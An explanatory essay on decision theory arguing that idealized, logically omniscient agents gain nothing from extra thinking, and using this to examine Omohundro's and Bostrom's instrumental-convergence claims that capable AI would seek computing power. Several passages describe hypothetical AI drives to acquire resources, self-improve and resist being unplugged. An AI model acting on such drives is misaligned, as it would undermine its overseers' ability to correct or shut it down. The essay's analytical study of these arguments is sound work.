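# Why idealized agent models assign no value to extra computation

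## Rational agents, logical knowledge and the puzzle about thinking

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between actions when it is unsure of their outcomes. An agent is anything that has goals and acts on them, such as a person, a firm or a robot. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists largely share one mathematical model of a rational agent. The agent has degrees of belief about the world, revises them as evidence comes in, and picks the action that does best on average according to those beliefs. Much of the theory of artificial intelligence starts from this model, including AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learning agent.

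Writers on the long-term risks of AI have also used the rational agent model to predict what goals very capable machines would pursue. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagined a rational chess robot whose only purpose is to win games against good players, and argued that it would try to get more computing power and money. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that agents with any of a wide range of ultimate aims would have reason to improve their own thinking and gather resources, including computers.

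Yet the standard model gives an agent no reason to want more computing power for thinking. Agents who fit the model "have no need to calculate anything", according to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a text on decision theory. The book uses chess as an example. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force a draw. Which of these is true follows from the rules, so an agent who fits the model would already know. If two such agents cared only about winning, they would agree to a draw or one of them would resign before the first move.

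The conflict appears even within a single paper. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to formalize Omohundro's argument, and their abstract lists "acquiring more computing power" first among the goals he had in mind. Their theorems, however, concern an agent that always finds the best possible strategy. In their remarks on future work, they suggest that incentives to acquire computing power may apply only to agents with limited reasoning, agents their model does not cover.

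The puzzle is about computation used to make better decisions. Computation can also produce things that an agent wants. For example, Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely. It would need hardware for that no matter how good its decisions already were.

### The standard model in small examples

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain today. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. For this person, leaving the umbrella at home has a utility of 100 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, while carrying it has a utility of 70 either way. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of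 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, and carrying it has an expected utility of 70, so the rational choice is to carry it.

*Updating* is the change in credences when evidence arrives. Suppose the barometer falls before 80 percent of rainy days and before 20 percent of dry ones, and this morning it fell. Before looking, the agent had a credence of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in "falling barometer and rain" and of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 in "falling barometer and no rain". Those are the only possibilities left, so the credence in rain rises to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73. Had the barometer held steady, the same arithmetic would have lowered it to about 0.14. The expected utility of leaving the umbrella at home would then have been about 86, and the agent should have left it there. Even a perfectly rational agent can therefore have good reason to look at the barometer, because looking can change its choice. Writers often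 call an agent that follows these rules a Bayesian.

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants only as a means. Omohundro's robot has winning at chess as a final goal and money as an instrumental goal, because it can use money to buy chess books and pay tutors. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals.

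*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* insists that the rule of maximizing expected utility determines which action is rational but leaves open how the agent arrives at it. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, and habits and instincts are fine if they lead to the right act. But then it is odd that the agent in the model *always* arrives at the right act, since it can hardly do so by luck.

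Part of the explanation is an assumption called *logical omniscience*. An agent whose credences obey the laws of probability gives probability 1 to every logical truth and to everything that follows from what it is already certain of. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats this property as rather central to the classical Bayesian idea of rationality. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* again provides an example, an offer of £100 for giving the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The factors, 181 and 457, follow from simple facts of arithmetic that nearly everyone accepts. Most people would not collect the money, but a logically omniscient agent would, because it would be as sure of the factors as it is that 2 + 2 = 4.

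An *idealized agent* is logically omniscient and finds its best action instantly, without using any resources. A *bounded agent* is one whose beliefs and choices depend on how much computation it can do. All people and actual computers are bounded. For example, someone who has no answer about 82,717 after ten seconds may well have one after ten minutes with a calculator.

Telling a bounded agent to obey the laws of probability is not enough. As *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out, obeying those laws takes computation, so there is no reason to expect that a limited machine's estimates will satisfy them. A bigger computer brings a bounded agent closer to logical omniscience but can never make it logically omniscient. Demski and Garrabrant draw on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, the result that no computable system of axioms settles every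 question in a sufficiently rich part of mathematics. They infer that no computable set of credences can be consistent with such a theory, either.

### Two kinds of ignorance

A person can be equally unsure whether it will rain tomorrow and whether the billionth digit of pi is even. To find out about the rain, they need evidence from the world, which they can get by consulting a barometer or waiting. Reflecting on what they already believe won't settle it. But if they know the definition of pi, they could work out the digit by calculation alone, because the definition fixes every digit.

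*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about something that already follows from one's beliefs, while empirical uncertainty is about which world one is in. If an agent had drawn every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, any uncertainty it still had would be empirical. It would still be unsure about the rain, but not about the digit.

Whether a question calls for calculation or evidence from the world depends on what the agent believes, and not just on the topic. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows the exact mathematical description of her universe but is still unsure of most of what it implies. For her, whether it will rain tomorrow is a matter of calculation. In practice, a person can also use evidence from the world to answer a mathematical question, such as by looking up a digit of pi in a printed table. But the table only records the result of somebody else's calculation,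 and the person could in principle have calculated the digit without it.

The standard model of a rational agent allows for empirical uncertainty but not logical uncertainty. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, and he may press a button just to find out. But once he knows the game, he knows what every sequence of button presses would do, so more thinking would tell him nothing new. He never has to consider how to use his own brain, because he is optimizing only the game.

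Logical uncertainty is everywhere in ordinary life, and people sometimes depend on it. Thomason (2016), in *Remarks on the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, gives the example of encryption. To break a standard method, an eavesdropper has to split a very large number into its two prime factors. The number determines those factors, so an eavesdropper who has it lacks no information in the logical sense. The document is safe because the calculation could take longer than the expected life of the universe. This sort of encryption would not protect it from a logically omniscient eavesdropper. Thomason finds the same difficulty in microeconomics and psychology, wherever a theory assumes that people have drawn conclusions they may be unable to reach, and he judges none of the available formal treatments adequate.

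Planning problems have the same structure. An agent can have a perfectly accurate map, with every distance on it, and not know the shortest route through fifty towns. It has all the facts it needs but has not finished working out what they imply, and for many realistic problems it never will. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, count such problems among the reasons why the dominant theories of rational choice, all of which assume logical omniscience, are unrealistic.

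### The digit bet

The classic example of logical uncertainty is a bet on a remote digit of pi, which comes from a short paper by the statistician Leonard Savage, *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Savage remarked that a person who had to risk money on such a digit could comply fully with the theory only by computing it, which would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether the attempt would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who took up the problem, stressed that it is entirely general, since the theory requires people to act on the logical implications of everything they know.

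The theory requires an agent to be certain of the right answer, but it doesn't require the agent to compute it. A person can become certain only by working the answer out, while an idealized agent is certain from the start. Savage's version is therefore consistent with the claim that ideal agents never need to calculate, although the two can seem to clash.

A version with definite numbers lets us compare different models of the agent on the same problem. In the *digit bet*, an agent has to say whether a remote digit of pi is even or odd. A right answer is worth 100 units of utility and a wrong answer is worth 0. The agent can say "even", say "odd", or give up 5 units to calculate the digit exactly before answering.

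The agent knows what pi is and has a correct method for calculating its digits, so it isn't missing any evidence about the world. The digit is too far out for anyone to have memorized, but a machine can compute it at the stated price. The agent cares only about the payment and the cost, so knowing the digit is valuable to it only if that improves its answer. The cost is far below the prize, so this differs from the case Savage complained of, in which computing is wasteful whatever the answer turns out to be.

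Oesterheld and colleagues consider a similar bet in which the necessary calculation is probably infeasible. One option pays the value of the 10<sup>100</sup>-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. They write that the only advice that follows from Bayesian decision theory is to calculate the digit and take the first option if it is 1. They have a strong intuition that an agent who cannot predict the digit better than chance should take the 0.6, and they want a theory that explains why.

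It is natural to describe such an agent as having a credence of 0.5 in each possible value of the digit. As far as Oesterheld and colleagues knew, nobody had established whether there is a way to guess the *n*-th digit better than at random in substantially fewer than *n* steps. In the digit bet, too, a bounded agent that has not yet calculated seems to have no grounds for preferring "even" to "odd". But a credence of 0.5 in each violates the laws of probability, which require a credence of 1 in whichever answer follows from the definition of pi. The standard model therefore cannot describe a person's uncertainty before the bet, and it is hard to see how it could assign a value to resolving that uncertainty.

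Logical omniscience seems the obvious reason that idealized agents gain nothing from thinking, but these agents also make their choices instantly and without using any resources, and separating the two assumptions takes some care. Replacing the assumption responsible is harder than identifying it. Once credences no longer obey the usual laws, the theory needs another way to distinguish sensible credences from foolish ones. It also has to weigh the benefit of a calculation against the time and resources it takes, before anyone knows the result. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) describes a complete decision theory that accounts for the resources used in computation as a larger goal, not yet reached. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no such theory can give the best use of, say, ten hours on a particular computer for every possible problem, and they settle for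 agents that learn to do well over a long series of decisions.

The answer affects the predictions about AI. If thinking has value only for bounded agents, then a proof about idealized agents cannot establish that almost any capable agent would seek computing power to think better. That claim has to rest on a model of bounded agents.

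## What the informal lists of instrumental goals say about thinking better

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. He started with self-improvement: a system with goals would want to understand how it works and make itself better. It would then want to clarify its goals, express them as a utility function, and act more like the rational agent of economics. He discussed the other drives after these, including protecting the utility function, avoiding harm and acquiring resources.

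*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, gives a shorter version with the chess robot as its example. Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it runs on neural networks or a theorem prover. A powerful system can change its own software or hardware. If the robot finds a more efficient algorithm or a faster way to learn, it will play better in every game from then on. The harm from a bad change would last just as long, especially if the change altered the robot's goals, so Omohundro expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. He also thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement, because a robot designed to feel revulsion at editing its own code might build another machine to do the new computations instead.

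Omohundro treats computing power separately, as a resource. He wrote that all computation and physical action requires space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. He added, "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, quotes this passage and lists "acquiring computing resources for thought" among the strategies that almost any advanced agent would follow.

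In his 2013 post on universal drives, Omohundro sorted the drives into four groups: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. Thinking better falls under the last three. A robot with these drives wants more computers to run its algorithms on, search algorithms that get more out of the computers it has, and a redesign that removes any irrationality in how it chooses. Omohundro also proposed a "resource balance principle" for dividing up resources, under which an extra unit should add the same expected utility wherever it goes. He applied it to computation and to the effort a system spends on mathematical theorems. Only a bounded agent needs such a rule for theorems, because a logically omniscient one knows them all.

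### The pressure to be consistent

Another reason Omohundro expected machines to become more rational is that irrational agents can be exploited. Omohundro's talk gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, using up time and energy without getting anywhere better by their own standards. A bookmaker can similarly exploit an agent with inconsistent credences by offering bets that each look good to the agent but together guarantee a loss.

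Competitors in markets and in nature exploit such weaknesses only after finding them. A machine that can inspect its own design could look for all of its weaknesses. Omohundro concluded that it would have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", and that in the limit it would behave as a rational economic agent.

The proviso about expense is important. Fixing a circular preference takes little computation, and ranking the three cities consistently wouldn't make a robot better at chess. But complete consistency includes logical omniscience, so the robot would also have to settle every question like the digit bet, and it would never finish.

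Bostrom doubts that the threat of exploitation gives agents much reason to be consistent. An agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the mental effort of fixing them. This seems right to me about most agents, but it doesn't affect the simpler argument for self-improvement, that better algorithms win more games.

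### Bostrom's version

Bostrom calls the general claim the *instrumental convergence thesis*, and he means it to hold across a wide range of final goals and situations. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People don't have a drive to file tax returns, but most file them because doing so avoids trouble that would interfere with what they want.

Cognitive enhancement is one of his convergent goals. Improvements in rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions, which makes the agent more likely to achieve its final goals. Better thinking also turns up under two of his other headings. Under technology, he mentions algorithms that would let a software agent's mind run faster on the same hardware. Under resources, he imagines a superintelligence, an agent that reasons far better than any human, that cares only about its home planet. It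 could still gather matter from elsewhere to build computers and calculate better ways of using what is at home. (He also has in mind computers that run or build things the agent wants.)

Bostrom does not think that every agent would want to be smarter. Besides the agent with harmless inconsistencies, he describes several exceptions:

- An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence and knowledge.
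- Thinking takes time, effort, storage and processing, and may not be worth the cost. The sea squirt larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good, and then digests part of its own brain.
- An agent might want to be ignorant of certain facts for its own sake.
- Ignorance can also help in dealing with others, for instance when an agent needs to make a commitment or send a signal.

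The other extreme is an agent that could become the first superintelligence. Bostrom thinks such an agent would place a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement if its goals are fairly unbounded and being first would let it shape the future as it liked. He makes this strong claim only for that special case.

### Where the argument needs a bounded agent

Omohundro and Bostrom both rely on a short argument:

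1. An agent that thinks better makes better decisions.
2. Better decisions serve almost any final goal.
3. So agents with almost any final goal have an instrumental reason to think better.

A further premise, that more computing power helps an agent think better, extends the conclusion to computers.

The claim that better decisions serve almost any goal is hard to dispute, since a better decision here just means one that serves the agent's goals better. But better thinking leads to better decisions only if the agent's decisions can still improve. A person facing the digit bet can improve on a guess by calculating the right answer, while an idealized agent would have given that answer without the calculation.

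The claim that an agent with almost any final goal would benefit from thinking better assumes that the agent's reasoning is imperfect. The words "almost any" can hide this assumption because they lead us to vary only the goal. The claim still holds if we replace chess with paperclips or diamonds, but it fails for all three if the agent reasons perfectly, because the agent already makes the best available decision about each.

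Bostrom's exceptions don't include an agent that already decides perfectly. The closest is the agent that can consult a reliable expert, since an idealized agent is in much the same position as someone whose expert is always right, answers instantly and charges nothing. The omission is understandable because Bostrom is trying to predict the behavior of agents that someone might actually build, and even a superintelligence would run on a finite computer.

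Bostrom also says that agents will value many kinds of information "for similar reasons" to those for valuing cognitive enhancement. In a footnote he gives the standard definition of the value of information as the expected value of the best decisions made with the information, minus the expected value of the best decisions made without it. This value is never negative in the standard model, and it is zero for information that would never change a decision. Because the definition compares *best* decisions in both cases, this reason to seek information applies even to an idealized agent, which can still gain from looking at a barometer. The same agent gains nothing from a faster processor that it would use only to think.

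A strategy is convergent only if, for most goals, it beats the alternatives and not just doing nothing. Arbital illustrates this with a plane ticket to San Francisco. Paying $20,000 for one would get you there, but that is no reason to do it if somebody else sells the ticket for $400. Similarly, even if more computing power would be useful to a bounded agent, the agent has to compare buying more computers with acting now on the thinking it has already done, or with spending the same money on something else.

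### Systems on the way to full rationality

Omohundro's argument for the self-improvement drive is odd because a machine that had reached his ideal, the rational economic agent, would have no reasoning left to improve. He expects machines to approach this ideal by improving themselves. Several of his other drives follow from the ideal itself. For example, a perfectly rational chess robot would still resist being unplugged, because an unplugged robot wins no games.

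In slides from 2011, Omohundro wrote of self-improvement that "Every limited AI will want to do this" and, directly below, "Fully rational systems have no need". The same slides list four theorems about rational systems, which concern keeping their utility functions, resisting changes to them, resisting shutdown and seeking resources, but not self-improvement.

Omohundro usually attached a condition to the drive to self-improve. In a magazine article that his company, Self-Aware Systems, posted in 2012, he wrote that the chess robot will be motivated to become more rational if it is not yet behaving fully rationally. He shortened this to "If irrational, increase rationality" in *Positive Artificial Intelligence* (2014). But the abstract of one of his 2011 talks, also on the Self-Aware Systems site, includes self-improvement among the drives of "uncontrolled rational systems". He seems to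 use "rational" in two senses, sometimes for any system that picks actions to serve its goals and sometimes only for a system that always picks the best action. The chess robot is rational in the first sense, so it can still have reason to improve its algorithms.

He therefore attributes the drive to systems that have not reached the ideal, which in practice means nearly all systems. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, supported this with a calculation. Suppose an agent receives one of *S* possible sensations and takes one of *A* possible actions at each of *N* steps. The rational action is the one with the highest expected utility, summed over every possible sequence of future sensations, assuming the agent will keep choosing rationally. A straightforward computation takes on the order of *N* × *S*<sup>*N*</sup> × *A*<sup>*N*</sup> operations. With ten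 sensations, ten actions and twenty steps, that is about 2 × 10<sup>41</sup>. A computer that performed a billion billion operations per second would need hundreds of thousands of times the age of the universe.

Omohundro defined *rationally shaped* systems to describe agents that lack the time and memory to be fully rational. A fully rational shaper considers every system that fits within some limit on time and memory, and picks the one whose behavior has the highest expected utility. The chosen system is a simple machine with an internal state. Each new sensation changes the state, and the state determines the action. Evolution, AI researchers and parents all count as shapers in a loose sense.

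As the limit rises, the best system takes on a different structure. Omohundro's slides give an example for several of the stages:

- With almost no computation, the best system always does the same thing. This is enough in a world with food at the left end and electric shocks at the right, where it should always move left.
- A stimulus-response system reacts to what it senses now. On a grid with food in the middle, it can step toward the food from wherever it is.
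- A simple learner can face two levers with unknown chances of paying out, try both for a while, and then stick to the one that seems better.
- A system that deliberates can store compact descriptions of many complicated worlds and work out the details once it knows which one it is in.
- A system that reasons about its own reasoning can manage its time, choose what to train on, and decide what to delegate.

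Self-improving systems come next, and full rationality comes last. Omohundro plotted utility against computing power along this progression. More computing power can never make the shaper's best choice worse, because every system that fit within the old limit still fits within the new one. The gains stop once a system within the limit takes the best action in every situation.

Unlike the standard model of a single idealized agent, the model gives computing power a value. It also shows that "every limited AI" is too broad. The machine that always moves left is extremely limited, but it already acts perfectly in its own world, so a bigger computer would not help it. Omohundro ranks tasks by how much computation each task's simplest optimal agent needs, and his graphs include the resources computing uses as well as its benefit. By his account, a limited system has reason to improve its thinking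 only when the task requires more than it can do and the improvement is worth the resources it takes.

A system must also be able to notice that it has such a reason. Arbital says that an agent won't automatically see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program that tends to achieve more of its goals with more resources. A system could also come to seek computing power without this understanding, if programmers add computing power, the system does better, and training reinforces whatever behavior led to this. But a stimulus-response machine would not look for more computing power just because it was short of it.

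In Omohundro's model, a shaper with unlimited powers of reasoning notices which changes would help. A system that improves itself has to act as its own shaper with only limited reasoning, so it may misjudge those changes. Omohundro therefore only conjectured that self-improving minds converge on good approximations to the best mind for their computational resources.

Even if true, the conjecture concerns making the best use of a given amount of computing power, not getting more. The basic model holds computing power fixed while the shaper chooses, although Omohundro predicted that weaker systems would be driven to increase their resources and improve themselves. On a slide headed "Expanding Minds", Omohundro proposed extending the model to allow actions that increase a system's computing power, and gave the human genome, with only about 23,000 genes, as an example of a plan for expansion.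 The slide contains no theorem about when such a system would choose to expand.

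## Why a logically omniscient agent gains nothing from more thought

A calculation has a result, just as an observation does, so the definition of the value of information that Bostrom cites can put a value on working out a digit of pi as well as on looking at a barometer. For an idealized agent, the value of the calculation is always exactly zero, or negative if it uses time or other resources.

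### Good's theorem

In a 1957 paper, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer a probability that takes more evidence into account. Someone betting on a horse called Eclipse might know only that the champion jockey will ride it, or might know much more about the race. On the theory Ayer was criticizing, the horse has a different probability of winning relative to each body of evidence, and both probabilities are correct, yet nobody would want to bet knowing only about the jockey.

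The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, proving that an agent who maximizes expected utility can expect to do at least as well by making a free observation before choosing. Others had reached the idea earlier. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, credits the logician Janina Hosiasson with a closely related argument from 1931 and also mentions an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a proof in Leonard Savage's 1954 book.

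Suppose an agent can either choose an action now or first make an observation *E*, which has several possible results *e*. Let *P*(*e*) be the agent's credence that the result will be *e*. Let EU(*a*) be the expected utility of action *a* as things stand, and EU(*a* | *e*) its expected utility once the agent has updated on *e*. With "max" for the highest value among the available actions,

value of learning *E* = Σ<sub>*e*</sub> *P*(*e*) × max<sub>*a*</sub> EU(*a* | *e*) − max<sub>*a*</sub> EU(*a*).

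The sum is what the agent can expect if it looks at the result and then does whatever seems best, and the last term is what it can expect if it chooses now. According to Good's theorem, the difference is never negative, and it is zero when no result would change the choice.

The proof is short:

1. The expected utility of any action now is the average of its expected utilities after each possible result, weighted by the agent's credence in that result. In symbols, EU(*a*) = Σ<sub>*e*</sub> *P*(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*).
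2. Let *a*\* be an action that is best now. It will still be available after the observation, so whatever the result, the best action then is at least as good as *a*\*. In symbols, max<sub>*a*</sub> EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ EU(*a*\* | *e*).
3. Multiply both sides by *P*(*e*) and add up over the results. The left side becomes the expected utility of looking first. By step 1, the right side becomes EU(*a*\*), which is the expected utility of choosing now.

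If *a*\* is still the best action after every result that has positive credence, the two sides are equal. If at least one of those results would make another action better, looking first is strictly better.

Step 2 is based on the idea that an agent can always ignore what it learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) gives this as the classical reason why information cannot have negative value. The paper also shows that this guarantee can fail for an agent that has imprecise credences, judges its options by the worst case, and must act on whatever it learns.

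The barometer from the umbrella example illustrates the theorem. Before looking, the agent's best choice is to carry the umbrella, which is worth 70 units. The agent has a credence of 0.44 that the barometer has fallen, in which case carrying the umbrella is still best and still worth 70. It has a credence of 0.56 that the barometer has held steady, in which case leaving the umbrella at home is worth about 85.7. Looking first is therefore worth 0.44 × 70 + 0.56 × 85.7, or about 78.8 units. The value of the information is the difference, 8.8 units, and the agent should be willing to give up as much as that to see the barometer.

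Looking would be worth nothing if the agent were already certain of the result, as Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*.

### The value of a calculation

Now let *E* be a calculation. For instance, a program might print 0 if a remote digit of pi is even and 1 if it is odd. Only one of these outputs is logically possible. Call it *r*. A logically omniscient agent gives *r* a credence of 1 and the other output a credence of 0, so only one term of the sum survives:

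value of calculating = 1 × max<sub>*a*</sub> EU(*a* | *r*) − max<sub>*a*</sub> EU(*a*).

A logically omniscient agent is already certain of a calculation's result *r*, so updating on *r* changes none of its credences. EU(*a* | *r*) therefore equals EU(*a*) for every action *a*, and the calculation adds nothing to expected utility. If doing the calculation lowers utility by *c* units, its net value is −*c*.

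In the digit bet, a right answer pays 100 units and calculating costs 5. Suppose the digit is even. The idealized agent is certain of this, so saying "even" has an expected utility of 100 and saying "odd" has 0. Calculating first and then saying "even" has 95. If the digit is odd, the utilities of the two answers swap, but the agent still gets 100 by answering immediately and 95 by calculating first. We can therefore prove that the agent will score 100 even if we don't know which answer it will give.

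Raising the prize to a million units and cutting the penalty for computing to a hundredth of a unit wouldn't change the decision, because the agent already has the answer. Giving the agent a different final goal wouldn't change it either. The utilities in the formula would be different, but the formula would still subtract a number from itself.

### Why coherence requires certainty

The derivation depends on the agent giving the program's output a credence of 1. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) explain in *Inductive Coherence* why it must. They consider probabilities for the sentences of a formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. They call the probabilities *coherent* if they meet two conditions: every theorem has probability 1, and when the theory proves that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that at least one is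 true equals the sum of their separate probabilities.

When a program stops, the record of its steps is in effect a proof of what it printed. So if the sentence "this program prints 0" is true, it is a theorem, and coherent probabilities give it probability 1. This holds even for programs that would take longer to run than the universe will last. Garrabrant and colleagues describe coherence as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach "after thinking forever". They wanted to model uncertainty about computations that are too large to run, and coherent probabilities can't represent that uncertainty.

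An agent with coherent credences can still be unsure about sentences that Peano arithmetic leaves undecided, and it may give these any credences that fit together. Calculation can't reduce this uncertainty, because the output of any calculation that ends is a theorem, which the agent was already certain of and had already taken into account.

Running a program that never stops is no more useful. If the theory doesn't settle whether a particular program will ever stop, the agent may be unsure. Suppose it runs the program for a million steps and the program hasn't stopped. "This program does not stop within a million steps" is also a theorem, so the agent already knew it and has learned nothing from the run.

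Another common way of setting up credences, which Pettigrew (2024) uses in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, leads to the same certainty. It treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The digit of pi is the same in every possible world, so "the digit is even" is either the set of all worlds, which must have credence 1, or the empty set, which must have credence 0.

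A coherent agent can't expect to change its mind about logic even through open-ended reflection, which may not produce a definite output as a program does. Skyrms extends Good's theorem to cases where a person just thinks about a subject and hopes for some insight. The extension requires that the person's credence now equal the average of the credences they expect to have afterwards. A coherent agent's credence in a logical truth is already 1. Since no credence can be higher than 1, its later credences can average 1 only if they are all 1.

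### An agent that may calculate first

An agent that knows the digit might still seem to need to work out what to do. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz addresses this with a puzzle in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?* An agent at a fork in the road can go left, go right, or "Calculate", which means working out the expected utility of each direction and then taking the better one.

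Suppose going left has an expected utility of 60, going right has an expected utility of 70, and calculating first reduces utility by 2. If the agent has a credence of *p* that the calculation will lead it to go right, the expected utility of calculating is *p* × 68 + (1 − *p*) × 58. This is at most 68, so going right immediately is always better. The argument assumes that the calculation's recommendation gives no evidence about what lies in either direction. Schwarz thinks this assumption is safe in all but very unusual cases, because the recommendation depends only on the agent's own credences and utilities.

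It would be strange if nobody ever had reason to calculate expected utilities, and Schwarz considers two ways to avoid that conclusion. One is to compare calculating with other *ways of deciding*, such as trusting one's instincts, rather than with the act of going right. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, have a similar model in which an agent chooses an algorithm and the agent's utility can depend on how long the algorithm runs. Schwarz doubts that this addresses the central puzzle. An agent that must choose a way of deciding before it can decide seems to need a way of making that choice too, and so on forever. But if it can simply pick a way of deciding, it is hard to see why it can't simply go right.

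Schwarz's other answer is that the puzzle describes an agent that doesn't exist in the standard theory. If the agent knows its own credences and utilities, the recommendation follows from them by arithmetic, so a coherent agent is certain of it and *p* is 1. The formula for the value of calculating already contains the expected utilities of left and right. If the agent doesn't know its credences and utilities, it lacks the inputs for the calculation, and it is unclear how calculating would help. Schwarz concludes that when we ask whether someone should calculate, we have in mind a person whose credences are not coherent, and the standard theory doesn't cover such a person.

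### What the result assumes

The zero-value result depends on four assumptions:

- The agent's credences are coherent.
- The agent finds its best action at once and at no cost, and then takes it.
- Calculating has no effects on the world apart from its stated cost.
- No other agent reacts to what this one knows or to whether it calculates.

An agent with incoherent credences can give positive credence to more than one possible output, so the sum has more than one term and the calculation may change the agent's choice. Halpern and Pass describe a bet that pays $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and pays $1 for saying "pass". Many people without a computer would pass on any number that wasn't simple. To model these people, Halpern and Pass have to include "impossible" states, such as one in which a composite number is prime.

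But giving up coherence also undermines Good's theorem. Step 1 of the proof uses the laws of probability, so an agent that violates them has no guarantee that the value of a calculation is at least zero. As Schwarz notes, it is also unclear whether such an agent should maximize expected utility.

An agent can know something without being able to use it in time, so the assumption about finding the best action is needed even for a coherent agent that knows its own credences and utilities, and therefore knows which action is best. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes making a chess move that allows checkmate in two. Schwarz knew how every piece could move, so an explanation of the mistake would have contained no new information, but Schwarz had not put the facts together. Standard Bayesian theory leaves out this difficulty because it treats everything an agent knows as instantly accessible.

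An agent might also know the best action and fail to take it. Suppose an agent in the digit bet knows that the digit is even but blurts out "odd" one time in ten, and that careful thought would prevent the slip but reduce the payoff by 5 units. Answering immediately is worth 90 units on average and thinking first is worth 95, so the agent gains 5 units by thinking, although it learns nothing about pi.

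Good's theorem assumes that the agent chooses perfectly after the observation. In *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, Pruss (2026) points out that the theorem compares what a perfectly rational agent would choose with more information and with less, and that it is plainly false of imperfect agents. Skyrms describes a compulsive loser who updates correctly but then picks the worst available action, and so would use a tip about which horse will win only to avoid betting on it.

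Even an agent that will reason perfectly needs to be sure of this in advance. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent who thinks it might update badly can be rationally required to refuse free, relevant information. For example, someone at a racetrack who doesn't trust themselves to resist a charming stranger's bad advice may be right not to listen. Likewise, an agent that fears a long calculation will muddle its beliefs has reason to avoid the calculation, even if it is free.

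Pruss also raises a problem for perfectly rational agents in *evidential decision theory*, which rates an action by the utility the agent should expect given that it takes the action. A perfectly rational agent has no chance of taking the worse of two actions, and the theory can't rate an action that has probability zero. Savage's theory, which Good used, avoids this problem because it weights outcomes by the agent's credences in states of the world, without supposing that the agent has taken the action.

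Finding something out can have side effects that are harmful or useful whatever the answer is. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations* (Pruss, 2026) gives the example of a bet that a car has more than ten gallons of fuel, where starting the engine to read the gauge burns some of the fuel. Calculating also uses electricity and gives off heat, so an idealized agent in a cold room might run a long calculation just for the warmth.

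Pruss is also unsure how to state Good's theorem for experiments such as tossing a coin an extra time, because a toss that never happens has no result. Calculations don't have this problem, because the digit of pi is even or odd whether or not anyone works it out. Calculating it is more like looking at a coin that has already landed.

Free, true information can also leave a person worse off. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone who would most enjoy reading a crime novel, but not after a plot summary has revealed the villain.

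*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that guarantees about the value of information fail in games, where an agent's actions can alter the probabilities of the states it is betting on. The digit bet has a similar problem, because nobody who knew the agent was idealized would offer it. The agent might therefore gain by appearing to calculate, if a bookmaker took this as a sign that it didn't know the answer and offered it more bets.

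A predictor can reward calculating even more directly. In one of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor has put money in either a black box or a white one, depending on whether she expected the agent to look out of the window. The agent starts out 50 percent confident of each prediction. We can replace looking out of the window with calculating a digit of pi and choose the amounts to favor calculating:

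| What the predictor expected | Black box | White box |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will calculate | $2 | $0 |
| The agent will not calculate | $0 | $1 |

If the agent calculates, it will become confident that the predictor expected it to, and it will take the black box, which is worth $1 on its present credences. If it doesn't calculate, it will take the white box, which is worth $0.50 on the same credences. According to *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an act by what it would cause, calculating is therefore worth an extra 50 cents, and this value doesn't depend on the digit.

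### Thinking, information and computers

Under these four assumptions, thinking has no value to an idealized agent, but information and computers can still be valuable to it.

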